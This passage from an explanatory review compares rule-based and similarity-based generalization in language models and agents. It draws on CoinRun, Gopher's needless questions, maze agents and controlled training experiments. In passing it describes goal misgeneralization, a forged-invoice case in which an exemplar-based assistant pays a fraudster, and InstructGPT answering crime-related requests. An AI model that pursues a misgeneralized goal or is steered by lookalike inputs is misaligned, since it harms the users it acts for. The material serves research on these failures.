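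Hahn and Chater also require the learner to represent the rule or the examples and to use that representation. A planet's motion fits Newton's laws, for example, but the planet doesn't represent or use them. This requirement led them to class the standard neural networks of the 1990s as neither rule-based nor similarity-based, because such networks keep no record of past inputs to compare with a new one. That classification may not apply to a language model reading a prompt, because the examples are still in its input when it answers.

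Rules and similarity differ in practice even when they give the same answers. A system of rules can absorb a general statement in one step, but it is hard to revise from experience. Adding a case to a store of examples is easy, but there is no direct way to add a statement about a whole domain. Hahn and Chater conclude that people must combine the two, since they learn both from examples and from being told. A model must do the same when its prompt contains both an instruction and demonstrations.

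In 2005 the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos argued instead that rules and overall similarity are the two ends of one continuum. A judgement is rule-like if it depends on a small part of the relevant features, and similarity-like if most of them count about equally. The mismatch factors illustrate his view because they can change gradually from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.9, with no point where similarity stops and a rule begins.

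Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that this defines rules and similarity by a consequence of using them. On her view, the number of features that affect a judgement is evidence about the process behind it. Dasgupta and colleagues adopt the continuum, which suits a test that measures only behaviour and is reasonable if the aim is to predict what an assistant will do with the next invoice. But it leaves open how the assistant will respond when the owner rewrites her examples or replaces them with an instruction, because that depends on how the assistant uses the examples.

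### Plus and quus

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that no finite set of correct answers can establish which rule a language model has learned. They take the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past answers can't settle whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5.

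The rule "Archive large invoices from W" also fits the owner's three examples, just as quus fits the additions someone has already done. The partial exposure test can show whether a learner has adopted this alternative, but there are always others that fit, such as a rule that changes for invoices above £1 million.

The argument applies to people as well, so it cannot show that language models in particular lack rules. Kripke answers that a community corrects anyone who continues a practice wrongly. Barman and colleagues reply that a model under test faces only a fixed record of past judgements. That is true of a benchmark, but the owner of the inbox can correct her assistant whenever it misfiles something.

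One practical proposal is to test separately whether a model can state a general rule and whether it can apply one. In one such test, models received 214 arithmetic word problems and had to answer each with a formula instead of a number. If a farmer has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, the formula for the earnings is (a − b − c)d. The model then had to use its own formula on a problem with the same structure but a different story and quantities.

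Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second set of problems directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger quantities, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%, even though its formulas were nearly all correct. It calculated the right answer in only 90 of the 191 problems for which it had found the correct formula.

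These models are far behind the best current ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. The failures with large quantities are also ambiguous, because a model may have the rule but make mistakes in carrying it out, as people do when they multiply long numbers. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving models an explicit step-by-step procedure for addition, asking them to write out every step, and checking the steps. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums out of 100 right, but it had followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90.

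### One calculation that yields both patterns

Kripke's puzzle is about what justifies choosing one rule over another that fits equally well. Bayesian inference gives a partial answer, at least for a learner that starts with some expectations. Tenenbaum illustrated this with a number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts certain numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few of them and has to judge which other numbers the program would accept.

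The calculation begins with a large set of hypotheses, such as "even numbers", "powers of two" or "numbers from 15 to 24", and a prior probability for each. If the examples are random draws from the numbers the program accepts, a hypothesis that covers |h| numbers gives n examples a likelihood of

P(examples | h) = (1 ÷ |h|)ⁿ

as long as it covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Smaller hypotheses therefore get more credit for the same examples, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

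Suppose the first example is 16. The range contains 50 even numbers and six powers of two, from 2 to 64, so 16 is 50/6, or about 8, times as likely under the rule "powers of two" as under "even numbers". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is 8.33 to the fourth power, or about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. After 16 alone, many hypotheses are still plausible. The number 8 belongs to more of them than 87 does, so it gets a higher rating, and the ratings look like judgements of similarity. After four powers of two, one hypothesis dominates and the ratings become all or nothing, as if the learner had switched to a rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple mathematical property fits but many overlapping ranges do, so the ratings fall off gradually above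 and below the examples.

Eight people who played the game gave ratings that showed these three patterns. The full calculation accounted for 91% of the variance in their ratings. A version that ignored the sizes of hypotheses, and so measured only shared features, accounted for 74%. A version that always picked the smallest hypothesis accounted for 47%. An apparent change of method could therefore come from a single method applied to different amounts of evidence.

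Which rule a learner infers depends a good deal on its priors. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" also fits the four examples, and because it covers only four numbers, its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". People ignore both this rule and quus because they seem absurd from the start. A Bayesian learner rejects such rules only if its prior gives them a low enough probability.

Some psychologists doubt that this account replaces similarity. *Exhuming similarity*, a reply to a later version by Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, argues that the account misses important facts about how people compare things, and that people may form hypotheses by making such comparisons. Tenenbaum allows that the brain might approximate the full calculation with separate processes for rules and similarity.

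In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that language models learn from examples in a prompt by inferring the task the examples have in common. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and it can use the same ability to identify the task. It starts with a prior learned in training and updates it using the prompt as evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen with a simplified kind of artificial training text, but it remains unclear how closely large models follow the same process. If they do, a model should extend a goal more like a rule as the examples eliminate alternatives, and its choice among the remaining alternatives should depend on its prior.

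This account also complicates the partial exposure test. Suppose the learner assumes that the owner drew her archived examples at random from everything she would archive, and that X and W send equally many large invoices. "Large invoices from W" then covers half as many cases as "large invoices", so each archived invoice from W doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule. After ten, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. Such a learner would leave X's large invoice in the inbox because none of the archived examples came from X. It would do the same in the zero-shot condition, where the archived invoices also come only from W. Its accuracy would be equally low in both conditions, so its EvR would be about zero. A learner with the right rule would have the same EvR, so only the accuracies would show the difference. If the learner assumed instead that the owner had picked some invoices first and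 then decided what to do with each, the size principle would not apply, and the two rules would remain equally likely.

### What a convincing test has to vary

Repeating an example is an easy way to tell these accounts apart. When W's large invoice appears twice instead of once, a fixed rule about size gives the same answer as before, while the equal-weights exemplar model becomes more likely to archive X's large invoice (0.63 instead of 0.45). A Bayesian learner becomes less likely to archive it (0.20 instead of 0.33) if it treats the examples as random draws from the archive and starts with only the broad and narrow rules, each equally likely.

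A test should also swap the roles of the features, so that size determines the correct answer in one version and supplier does in the other. A fixed preference for size improves the results in one version and worsens them in the other, while exemplar-based generalization lowers accuracy under partial exposure in both. Dasgupta and colleagues made this swap with one pair of features in the photographs, "male" and "mouth open", using each as the discriminant in one version and the distractor in the other.

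The test must also vary the amount of irrelevant resemblance, because an exemplar model that imitates a rule can stop doing so as that resemblance grows. Consider the exemplar model that attends mostly to size, and a new invoice that shares small details with X's old one but none with W's. If each detail has the same weak factor as the supplier, 0.9, the probability of archiving falls from 0.92 with one such feature to 0.73 with 20 and 0.50 with 30. A rule about size would be unaffected. The model can keep imitating that rule only if it gives each detail less attention as the number of details grows. A test with two features cannot detect this difference, and real invoices have far more.

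Hahn and Chater also suggest looking at errors. Someone who misremembers a rule should make mistakes wherever it applies, whereas someone who misremembers one example should make mistakes only on similar cases. The equivalent test for a prompt is to change the label of one demonstration and see which answers change. Hahn and Chater think no single test of this kind can decide between rules and similarity in general, because each depends on assumptions about which features the learner notices. Several tests with the same result can be persuasive, in their view.

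Tests of language models also need invented names and arbitrary labels, so that the answers depend more on the examples in the prompt. Training data includes text about many real companies, and what a model learned about a supplier could affect how it files that supplier's invoices.

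## What each mode predicts for goal misgeneralization

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes, to train an agent to play it. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

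The character sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the success rate is only informative when compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even this small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Which goal the agent had learned is less obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the goal as going to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, so "go right" fits better. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned something different.

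Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter language model that produced the question "What's 6?", shows a similar failure from a prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example included questions about both unknown values before the answer, though the prompt's instruction allowed for "zero or more" unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it tended to produce a needless question before the answer. Gopher is an old model, but evaluators still check for needless questions. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with missing information, flags any agent that requests information the task already states.

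Gopher's questions fit both modes. The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" accounts for all the results. Similarity may also account for them if Gopher compared small pieces of text, so that a 6 in the usual place of an x led to the question that usually followed an x. If Gopher had copied whole examples, it would have asked two questions about an expression with one unknown.

### Why success on familiar cases settles nothing

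*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour out of distribution. The two modes of generalization have the same problem, because on a case very close to a demonstration, both similarity and any rule that fits the demonstrations favour the demonstrated action.

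Models that score almost perfectly on familiar kinds of input can still generalize differently to new kinds. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training strings were consistent with two rules: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or accept only those that are also properly nested. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But when tested on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, some models accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. Among models with two or three layers, which rule a model followed depended partly on the random seed.

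A small third group of models accepted new strings if they began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut gets half the invalid training strings wrong, so these models cannot have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from early in training. A model that scores well on familiar cases may therefore handle new ones with a shortcut that would have failed on the familiar cases.

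The course of learning can also mislead. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) simulated learners that store only examples of verbs and found that they can appear to have learned the abstraction first. The simulations used just two invented verb classes, so they show only that this is possible.

### Six predictions

The predictions in the table follow from the definitions of the two modes. They describe pure cases, and a real model may mix the two modes.

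| What varies | Rule-based | Exemplar-based | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the examples | A wrong rule fails equally near and far | The demonstrated behaviour fades with distance | Prompts with test cases at graded distances |
| Repeated or varied examples | Repetition changes nothing; variety eliminates wrong rules | Repetition strengthens the pull on close cases; variety spreads it | Prompts with equal numbers of copies or varied examples |
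| One counterexample | The wrong rule goes, and behaviour changes everywhere | Behaviour changes mainly in similar cases | Prompts with one added or relabelled example |
| Irrelevant features | No effect | The effect grows with the number of shared features | Partial exposure tests with many features |
| Kind of wrong behaviour | A new coherent goal, even in situations without precedent | A return to a familiar task | Agents in altered environments |
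| An added instruction | It applies to all cases at once | It has least effect beside a close example | Instructions crossed with the closeness of examples |

The exemplar-based predictions need one addition to the similarity calculation used for the invoices, namely what the model would do without any examples. If all the demonstrations show the same action,

P(demonstrated action) = S ÷ (S + b)

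Here S is the new case's summed similarity to the demonstrations, and b is the strength of the model's ordinary behaviour from training. Without b, the demonstrations would determine the action in every case, however strange. Suppose there are 16 identical demonstrations, each mismatched feature halves the similarity, and b is 1.

### Distance, repetition and counterexamples

With these numbers, a similarity-based learner has a 94% chance of taking the demonstrated action in a case identical to the demonstrations, 80% with two mismatches, 50% with four and 6% with eight. A rule-based learner shows no such decline. If its rule is wrong, it goes equally wrong wherever the rule departs from the intended goal, however far the case is from the demonstrations. Unusual cases can also be harder, so a study would again have to score ability separately.

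A network trained to find cheese in a maze shows something like the graded pattern. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to where the cheese was during training in others. Three features of the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese, and the network was more likely to go to cheese that was close by. This behavior is hard to describe as one fixed rule, but it only loosely supports the exemplar account, because closeness within a maze is different from resemblance to the training mazes.

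If 16 demonstrations that cover every combination of four irrelevant two-valued features replace the 16 identical ones, the exemplar-based learner performs the demonstrated action with 84% probability in every combination. With identical demonstrations, the probability ranged from 94% for a perfect match to 50% for a case that differed in all four features, so variety lowers it slightly near the original example and raises it much more for dissimilar cases.

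For a rule-based learner, varied examples help by eliminating rules such as "archive whatever W sends". Since both modes predict that variety helps, confirming this would not distinguish them. The effect of repetition is more informative, as it was with the invoices.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tested the effect of variety in training data. In some of the data, particular tokens (the units of text a model reads) always filled particular roles in a pattern, and the test reversed these assignments. Models trained on such data failed the test when the vocabulary had 100 tokens and passed when it was larger. Variety seems to have changed which mode the models used, a possibility that the calculation above leaves out.

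The modes differ most clearly in how they respond to a single counterexample. Suppose Gopher's prompt also showed a sum with no unknowns and an immediate answer. That example refutes "ask at least one question", so a learner that follows this rule should stop asking needless questions altogether, although a rule-plus-exception learner could memorize the new case and keep its rule. An exemplar-based learner should only ask them less often. For a sum that differs from the 16 old demonstrations in two features, the probability of a needless question falls from 80% to 67% if the sum is identical to the counterexample, and to 76% if it differs from the counterexample in two features.

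In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Their agents usually trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000 counterexamples. Adding more counterexamples reduced it further. They also trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere in a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept targeting the corner until the region was quite large.

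A strict rule learner would have given up "go to the corner" the first time the cheese was somewhere else. But the corner was still a good place to head for, and reinforcement learning adjusts a network gradually over many levels. A counterexample in a prompt would be a cleaner test.

Counterexamples are useful under either mode, and a developer can look for them systematically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimize its largest regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. An agent that follows "go right" has a large regret on a level where doing so misses the coin, so this training should give that level more weight than its frequency alone would.

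### Irrelevant details, coherent goals and instructions

Agents trained in mazes also favour some features over others. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained similar agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more. Either preference could come from a rule about a single feature, whereas an exemplar-based learner should also respond to several weak resemblances combined.

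Brown and Young's data show this kind of addition. They trained 108 agents, most of them on two different objects in turn, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They then built a model of how training gives value to objects. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on one goal, the model gives

value of new object = value of goal × overlap(new, goal) ÷ overlap(goal, goal)

where overlap counts shared features, weighted by how readily the network learns each of them, with some allowance for features that the network confuses. Value therefore spreads from the trained goal to other objects according to their similarity to it.

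The agents' preferences were also coherent. When Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This weakens the prediction that rules lead to coherent new goals and similarity leads back to familiar tasks, because similarity alone can produce a consistent ranking. Behaviour that continues where nothing resembles the training cases is better evidence for a rule. CoinRun comes close to providing this evidence, since no coin had ever been beyond the wall, but the agent had moved right in every level it completed.

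*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that returns to stored behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

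Nothing in the reward favoured refusing B questions. The refusals came with a character that the model already had, and the model could still answer the questions. But Alice's behaviour is a simple rule about labels, so a model can return to a familiar task and follow a rule at the same time. The experiment is deliberately artificial, but robots show a less tidy version of the same failure. In *DexJoCo* (2026), a policy entered much the same digits whatever it was instructed to enter.

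An instruction should affect the two modes differently even when the model takes it into account. A rule-based learner can replace its inferred rule with the stated one and apply it everywhere. In the exemplar calculation, an instruction to do something else competes with the examples. If it adds 4 to the denominator, the probability of the demonstrated action falls from 94% to 76% for a case identical to the demonstrations, and from 50% to 17% for one with four mismatches. The instruction has the least effect on the cases most similar to the examples. Similarly, people who knew the rule for Builders and Diggers still made mistakes on animals that looked like ones they had seen before.

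Gopher's needless questions fit this account, but they would also fit if the model had ignored the instruction altogether. A study can separate these explanations by keeping the instruction fixed and varying how similar the nearest demonstration is to the test case. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 160 computer and robot tasks, is partly suited to such a study. Each task comes in three versions whose rules require different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that always behaves the same way can satisfy at most one of them. The benchmark states the rule in text or shows it in a video, and a separate multiple-choice question checks whether the agent has understood it. To test the prediction about instructions, researchers would have to supply the text and the video together.

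### A dangerous failure in each mode

A learner that has picked up a wrong rule can do harm wherever the rule applies, and it follows the rule with its full ability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and incurred penalties. Following the partner had worked perfectly in training, and it is simpler than working out the order.

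A simple rule is therefore not necessarily the intended one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* about models that solve a problem in steps and can reread all their earlier work. Such a model can fit its training data with either the true rule or a shortcut that depends on text outside the current step. A bias toward simplicity favours the shortcut, which fails when the surrounding text changes. They prevent this shortcut by showing the model only the text that belongs to the current step.

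A rule can also be right in ordinary cases but too broad. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, including how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a conjecture that the developers rewarded the right behaviour but the model extended helpfulness to requests it should have refused.

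Extending a goal by similarity fails when two cases look alike but call for different actions. Suppose the owner of the inbox also lets her assistant pay bills, and 16 demonstrations show it paying supplier X. A fraudster then sends a copy of X's invoice with a different bank account number. Under the earlier assumptions, this single mismatch leaves an 89% probability that the assistant pays. An assistant following the rule "pay only into the account on file" would not pay. This failure is especially worrying because the fraudster controls how closely the forgery resembles a real invoice.

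The same tendency can protect the owner when a rule is too broad. If a solicitor writes to demand £50,000, an assistant with the rule "archive anything above £1,000" archives the letter. An exemplar-based assistant that has seen only invoices archived might find eight mismatches and archive the letter with a probability of only 6%. This protection depends on what the assistant does if it doesn't archive the letter. Leaving it in the inbox is harmless, but a model that tries to be as helpful as possible by default might reply and offer to pay.

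The two failures also differ in how easily a tester can find them. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer in every case where it departs from the intended goal, so a tester can expose it with one such case, if they think to try it. An exemplar-based assistant that refuses one forged invoice may still pay the next if it looks slightly more like a genuine one.

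## Controlled training experiments

It is hard to check whether a large language model's training data contained cases much like the ones in a test. Some researchers therefore train small networks on invented data, so that they know everything the data contains. Chan and colleagues did this in 2022 to compare how transformers generalize from information in their weights and from information in their context.

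### One test for weights and context

Each item was a list of 64 numbers. The first 32 represented one feature and the last 32 represented another. Each feature had ten classes, with some random variation within each class. In the inbox example, the first half might represent an invoice's size and the second half its supplier. The network, a 12-layer transformer, read 12 labeled items and then had to label one more.

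To test generalization from weights, the researchers kept the labels fixed throughout training and made the 12 labelled items useless for answering. Following the partial exposure test, they left one combination of features out of the training data. All ten networks always labelled the missing combination by the feature that decided the category.

Chan and colleagues first trained networks to use context, so that they could test how the networks generalized from it. Each training sequence contained three kinds of item, four of each, and ended with another item of one of these kinds. The labels changed at random between sequences, so a network could answer correctly only by using the examples in the sequence. It could do this either by applying a rule or by comparing the final item with earlier ones. In the in-context version of the partial exposure test, the networks gave the label required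 by the rule and the label of the item that shared the irrelevant feature equally often. Chan and colleagues included a third label to check for guessing, since a network that guessed would have chosen all three equally often.

The networks did not behave exactly like the exemplar model from psychology. The context showed the counterpart of W's large invoice twice as often as the other examples, but the networks' pattern was the same when the researchers stopped doubling it. For the invoices, the exemplar model predicted 63% with the doubling and 45% without. Perhaps the networks compared the new item with each kind of example and ignored the number of copies.

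Different training removed the reliance on similarity. In another experiment, every practice sequence ended with the missing combination, and the correct answer always followed the rule. The items and labels still changed each time, so the networks could not memorize the answers. After this training, the networks followed the rule on every new sequence. Attention, which compares the current item with earlier ones, may make similarity easier to learn, but it evidently doesn't prevent a transformer from using rules in context.

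### Larger language models

Chan and colleagues then gave the test to language models trained on web text, using nonsense words as labels for descriptions of coloured shapes. In one version, the label depended on colour. A red triangle and a red square were both "hib", a blue square was "fep", and the model had to label a blue triangle. In another version, the label depended on shape. Each prompt repeated its examples six times in shuffled order.

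A control prompt left out the red square, so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The largest model (70 billion parameters) tended to go by colour in this case. The researchers therefore measured rule use as the increase, relative to the control, in how often a model went by the deciding feature. The largest model showed an increase for both colour and shape. The increase was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion was close to purely exemplar-based.

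Size alone doesn't seem to explain this, because adding layers or attention heads to the small networks made no difference. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains a lot of rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up. Their experiment with sequences that required a rule shows that suitable training data can produce rule use, but it doesn't show that ordinary text is suitable. They would have had to train large models on different kinds of text to show that.

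As with EvR, an exemplar learner that shifts its attention to the useful feature could also produce the increase over the control. The models are four years old and much less capable than current ones. Labelling coloured shapes is very different from pursuing a goal, and the prompts contained no instruction, so the results show only how these models extended examples.

### The variety of the training data

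Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how training affects the way a network uses its context. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, and varied the number of chains in the set. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and each chain in the study had ten states.

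A network can do this in four ways. It can generalize, estimating the probabilities from the sequence it is given, or memorize, working out which training chain the sequence came from and using the probabilities stored for that chain. Either way, it can use one-point statistics (how often each state occurs) or two-point statistics (how often one state follows another). All the networks began by generalizing from one-point statistics, and what they did next depended on the number of training chains.

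| Chains in training | What the network did next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorized, first from one-point and gradually from two-point statistics. |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It switched abruptly to generalizing from two-point statistics, but eventually memorized. |
| More than about 7,000 | It switched to generalizing from two-point statistics and kept doing so. |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each of the two ways of solving the task. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of two-point generalization, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorization easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Of 64 networks trained on the same set of 94 chains, some learned to generalize early and others never did. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains a network can store and retrieve, and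 its value is an extrapolation from smaller sets.

A network that memorizes differs from one that generalizes from exemplars, because it uses the context only to recognize a task it has already learned. It can recognize a familiar chain from a shorter sequence than it would need to estimate the chain's probabilities from scratch, but it treats an unfamiliar chain as if it were a familiar one. An assistant that worked this way might take the owner's three invoices as examples of a common filing policy and apply the whole policy, including parts she never showed it.

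*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training tasks, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. Early in training, a preference for simplicity favours generalizing. As training continues, the accuracy gained by memorizing counts for more, which explains why a network can learn to generalize and later stop. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task.

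More varied training does not always help. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), networks trained on several families of functions could learn new functions from those families in context, but not combinations of families. A network whose training included just one combination was much more flexible. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that a network learned a rule from 30% of the rule's possible examples when it trained on nothing else, but failed when its training also included 5% of the examples of another rule. More data on the other rule could help.

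### Addition with a gap in the training data

The networks of Chan and colleagues followed a rule when they relied on their weights, but an experiment with arithmetic had a different result. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2, a small early language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right.

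They then laid out the sums on a grid, with one number along each side, and removed a square of 441 sums centred on 50 + 50 from the training data. The model trained on more than 95% of the grid but failed on sums near the middle of the square. It still answered correctly near the edges, where it had seen similar sums, and it made no mistakes when the square was only about ten numbers wide. An exemplar-based learner should show this decline in accuracy with distance from the training examples. Similar gaps appeared with larger models, including GPT-3.5, and with numbers up to 500.

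When the model learned to show its working and add digit by digit, it could now combine familiar steps into a new sum, but it could not carry out an unfamiliar step. For example, it could answer 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the missing square.

This result is compatible with the rule use Chan and colleagues found, because "rule" means something different in each study. In the partial exposure test, following the rule means attending to one feature and ignoring the other. Addition depends on both numbers, and its rule is a procedure for combining them. A network may be good at finding the one relevant feature and still fail to learn a procedure.

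### Rules that similar cases contradict

Small transformers can sometimes learn a rule even when similarity to the training examples points to the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained them to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps. In the main experiment, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray never gave the network the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any single cell changes the answer, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get the missing pattern wrong.

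Training still provided indirect evidence about the missing answer, because the networks predicted four steps in a row and a mistake on the missing pattern led to mistakes in later cells that did count in training. Only 8 of 80 networks found the answer in a short training run, but 47 of 60 did so in longer runs on patterns they had at first failed to learn. With a more complicated rule that had 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten networks succeeded, while none did when they predicted only one step at a time. The experiment shows that a transformer can go beyond similarity when its training penalizes the wrong rule, even indirectly, but it doesn't show how often large models do so.

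A goal often has several parts, and a new situation may make one of them impossible. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, tested a simple version of this case. They trained networks on strings that had equal numbers of a's and b's and put every a before every b. Then they gave the networks openings such as "bbaab", which already broke the order rule but could still be completed with equal numbers of each letter.

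The transformers made the numbers equal in 66% of cases, compared with 38% for an LSTM, an older type of network, and 15% for random choices. With nested brackets, they kept to the remaining rule 98% of the time. They did worse than chance when that rule required an even number of a's, but they had not learned this rule, since they also failed at it on ordinary strings. These figures are the best each network reached during training. Even so, the transformers often kept to one rule when the other was already broken, despite never having seen one apply without the other.

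### Training a model to recite the rule

The sums with a gap showed that examples alone may not teach a model a procedure, even when they include the working. Hu, Tang and their colleagues therefore put the procedure in the prompt, as a short computer program for adding two numbers digit by digit. They fine-tuned models to quote the relevant line of the program at each step, carry it out and write down the result, a method they call rule-following fine-tuning.

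The training sums had one to five digits. After training on only 100 of them, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy, over 40 percentage points better than after training on worked sums without the program. Llama-2-7B, a weaker open model, needed far more examples and reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% without the program.

In most of the remaining errors, the models chose the right line of the program but carried it out wrongly, for example by removing two digits from a list instead of one. In the terms used for goal misgeneralization, they had the right rule but sometimes lacked the ability to apply it. The models were also given both an instruction and training on how to follow it, so their success doesn't show what a written rule would do by itself.

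Later work found that this training carries over to other tasks. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, trained models to follow written rules on 76 tasks, then tested them on 12 others, such as repeatedly adding up the digits of a number. The models practised each new task on inputs of length 1 to 5 and were tested on lengths up to 30. They did better on the longer inputs than models that had practised only the new task. They also improved when given just a few examples of the new task in a prompt, so they seem to have learned something general about following rules.

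Barman and colleagues found that the models they tested were close to perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they tried from earlier work extended the range, but none prevented the collapse. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also cites evidence that models good at ordinary addition did badly when the sums used unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. People's accuracy usually falls gradually as sums get longer, so a sudden collapse suggests that the models' method is tied to the lengths in their training.

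### Facts that work in only one direction

In the experiments so far, models generalized from what they learned in training by rule in one kind of task and by similarity to known cases in another. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared learning from training with learning from context in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested what it could infer from them.

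One set of facts described fictional celebrities, for example by naming a woman and then the film she had directed. The test gave the film and asked for the director. The model was almost always right when its prompt contained all the facts, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it picked names that had been answers during training, whatever the question. In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on simple logical arguments, where the model had to combine statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

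The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with nonsense. After fine-tuning, the model could now make some reversals, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from related facts. Both methods did poorly when the only fact the training documents gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

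The researchers then used the model's in-context ability to improve its training data. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each statement, and to infer what followed from a document when read together with all the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences closed most of the gap and often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. The inferences stated conclusions that the model had not drawn from the original data during fine-tuning, without adding outside facts.

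A smaller experiment tested something closer to a goal than these facts. The model learned an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions and had to apply the procedure's rules in combinations it had not seen. Learning from context again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and the nonsense words may have made reasoning in context harder than ordinary words would have.

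### Reconciling the two comparisons

Chan and colleagues found that models generalize by rule from information in their weights and by similarity from information in context, while Lampinen and colleagues found that models make more flexible inferences from context. However, Chan and colleagues tested how many features determine a label, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a fact in a form other than the one it was taught. A network can pass the first test by ignoring an irrelevant feature and still fail the second because it can't reverse a statement.

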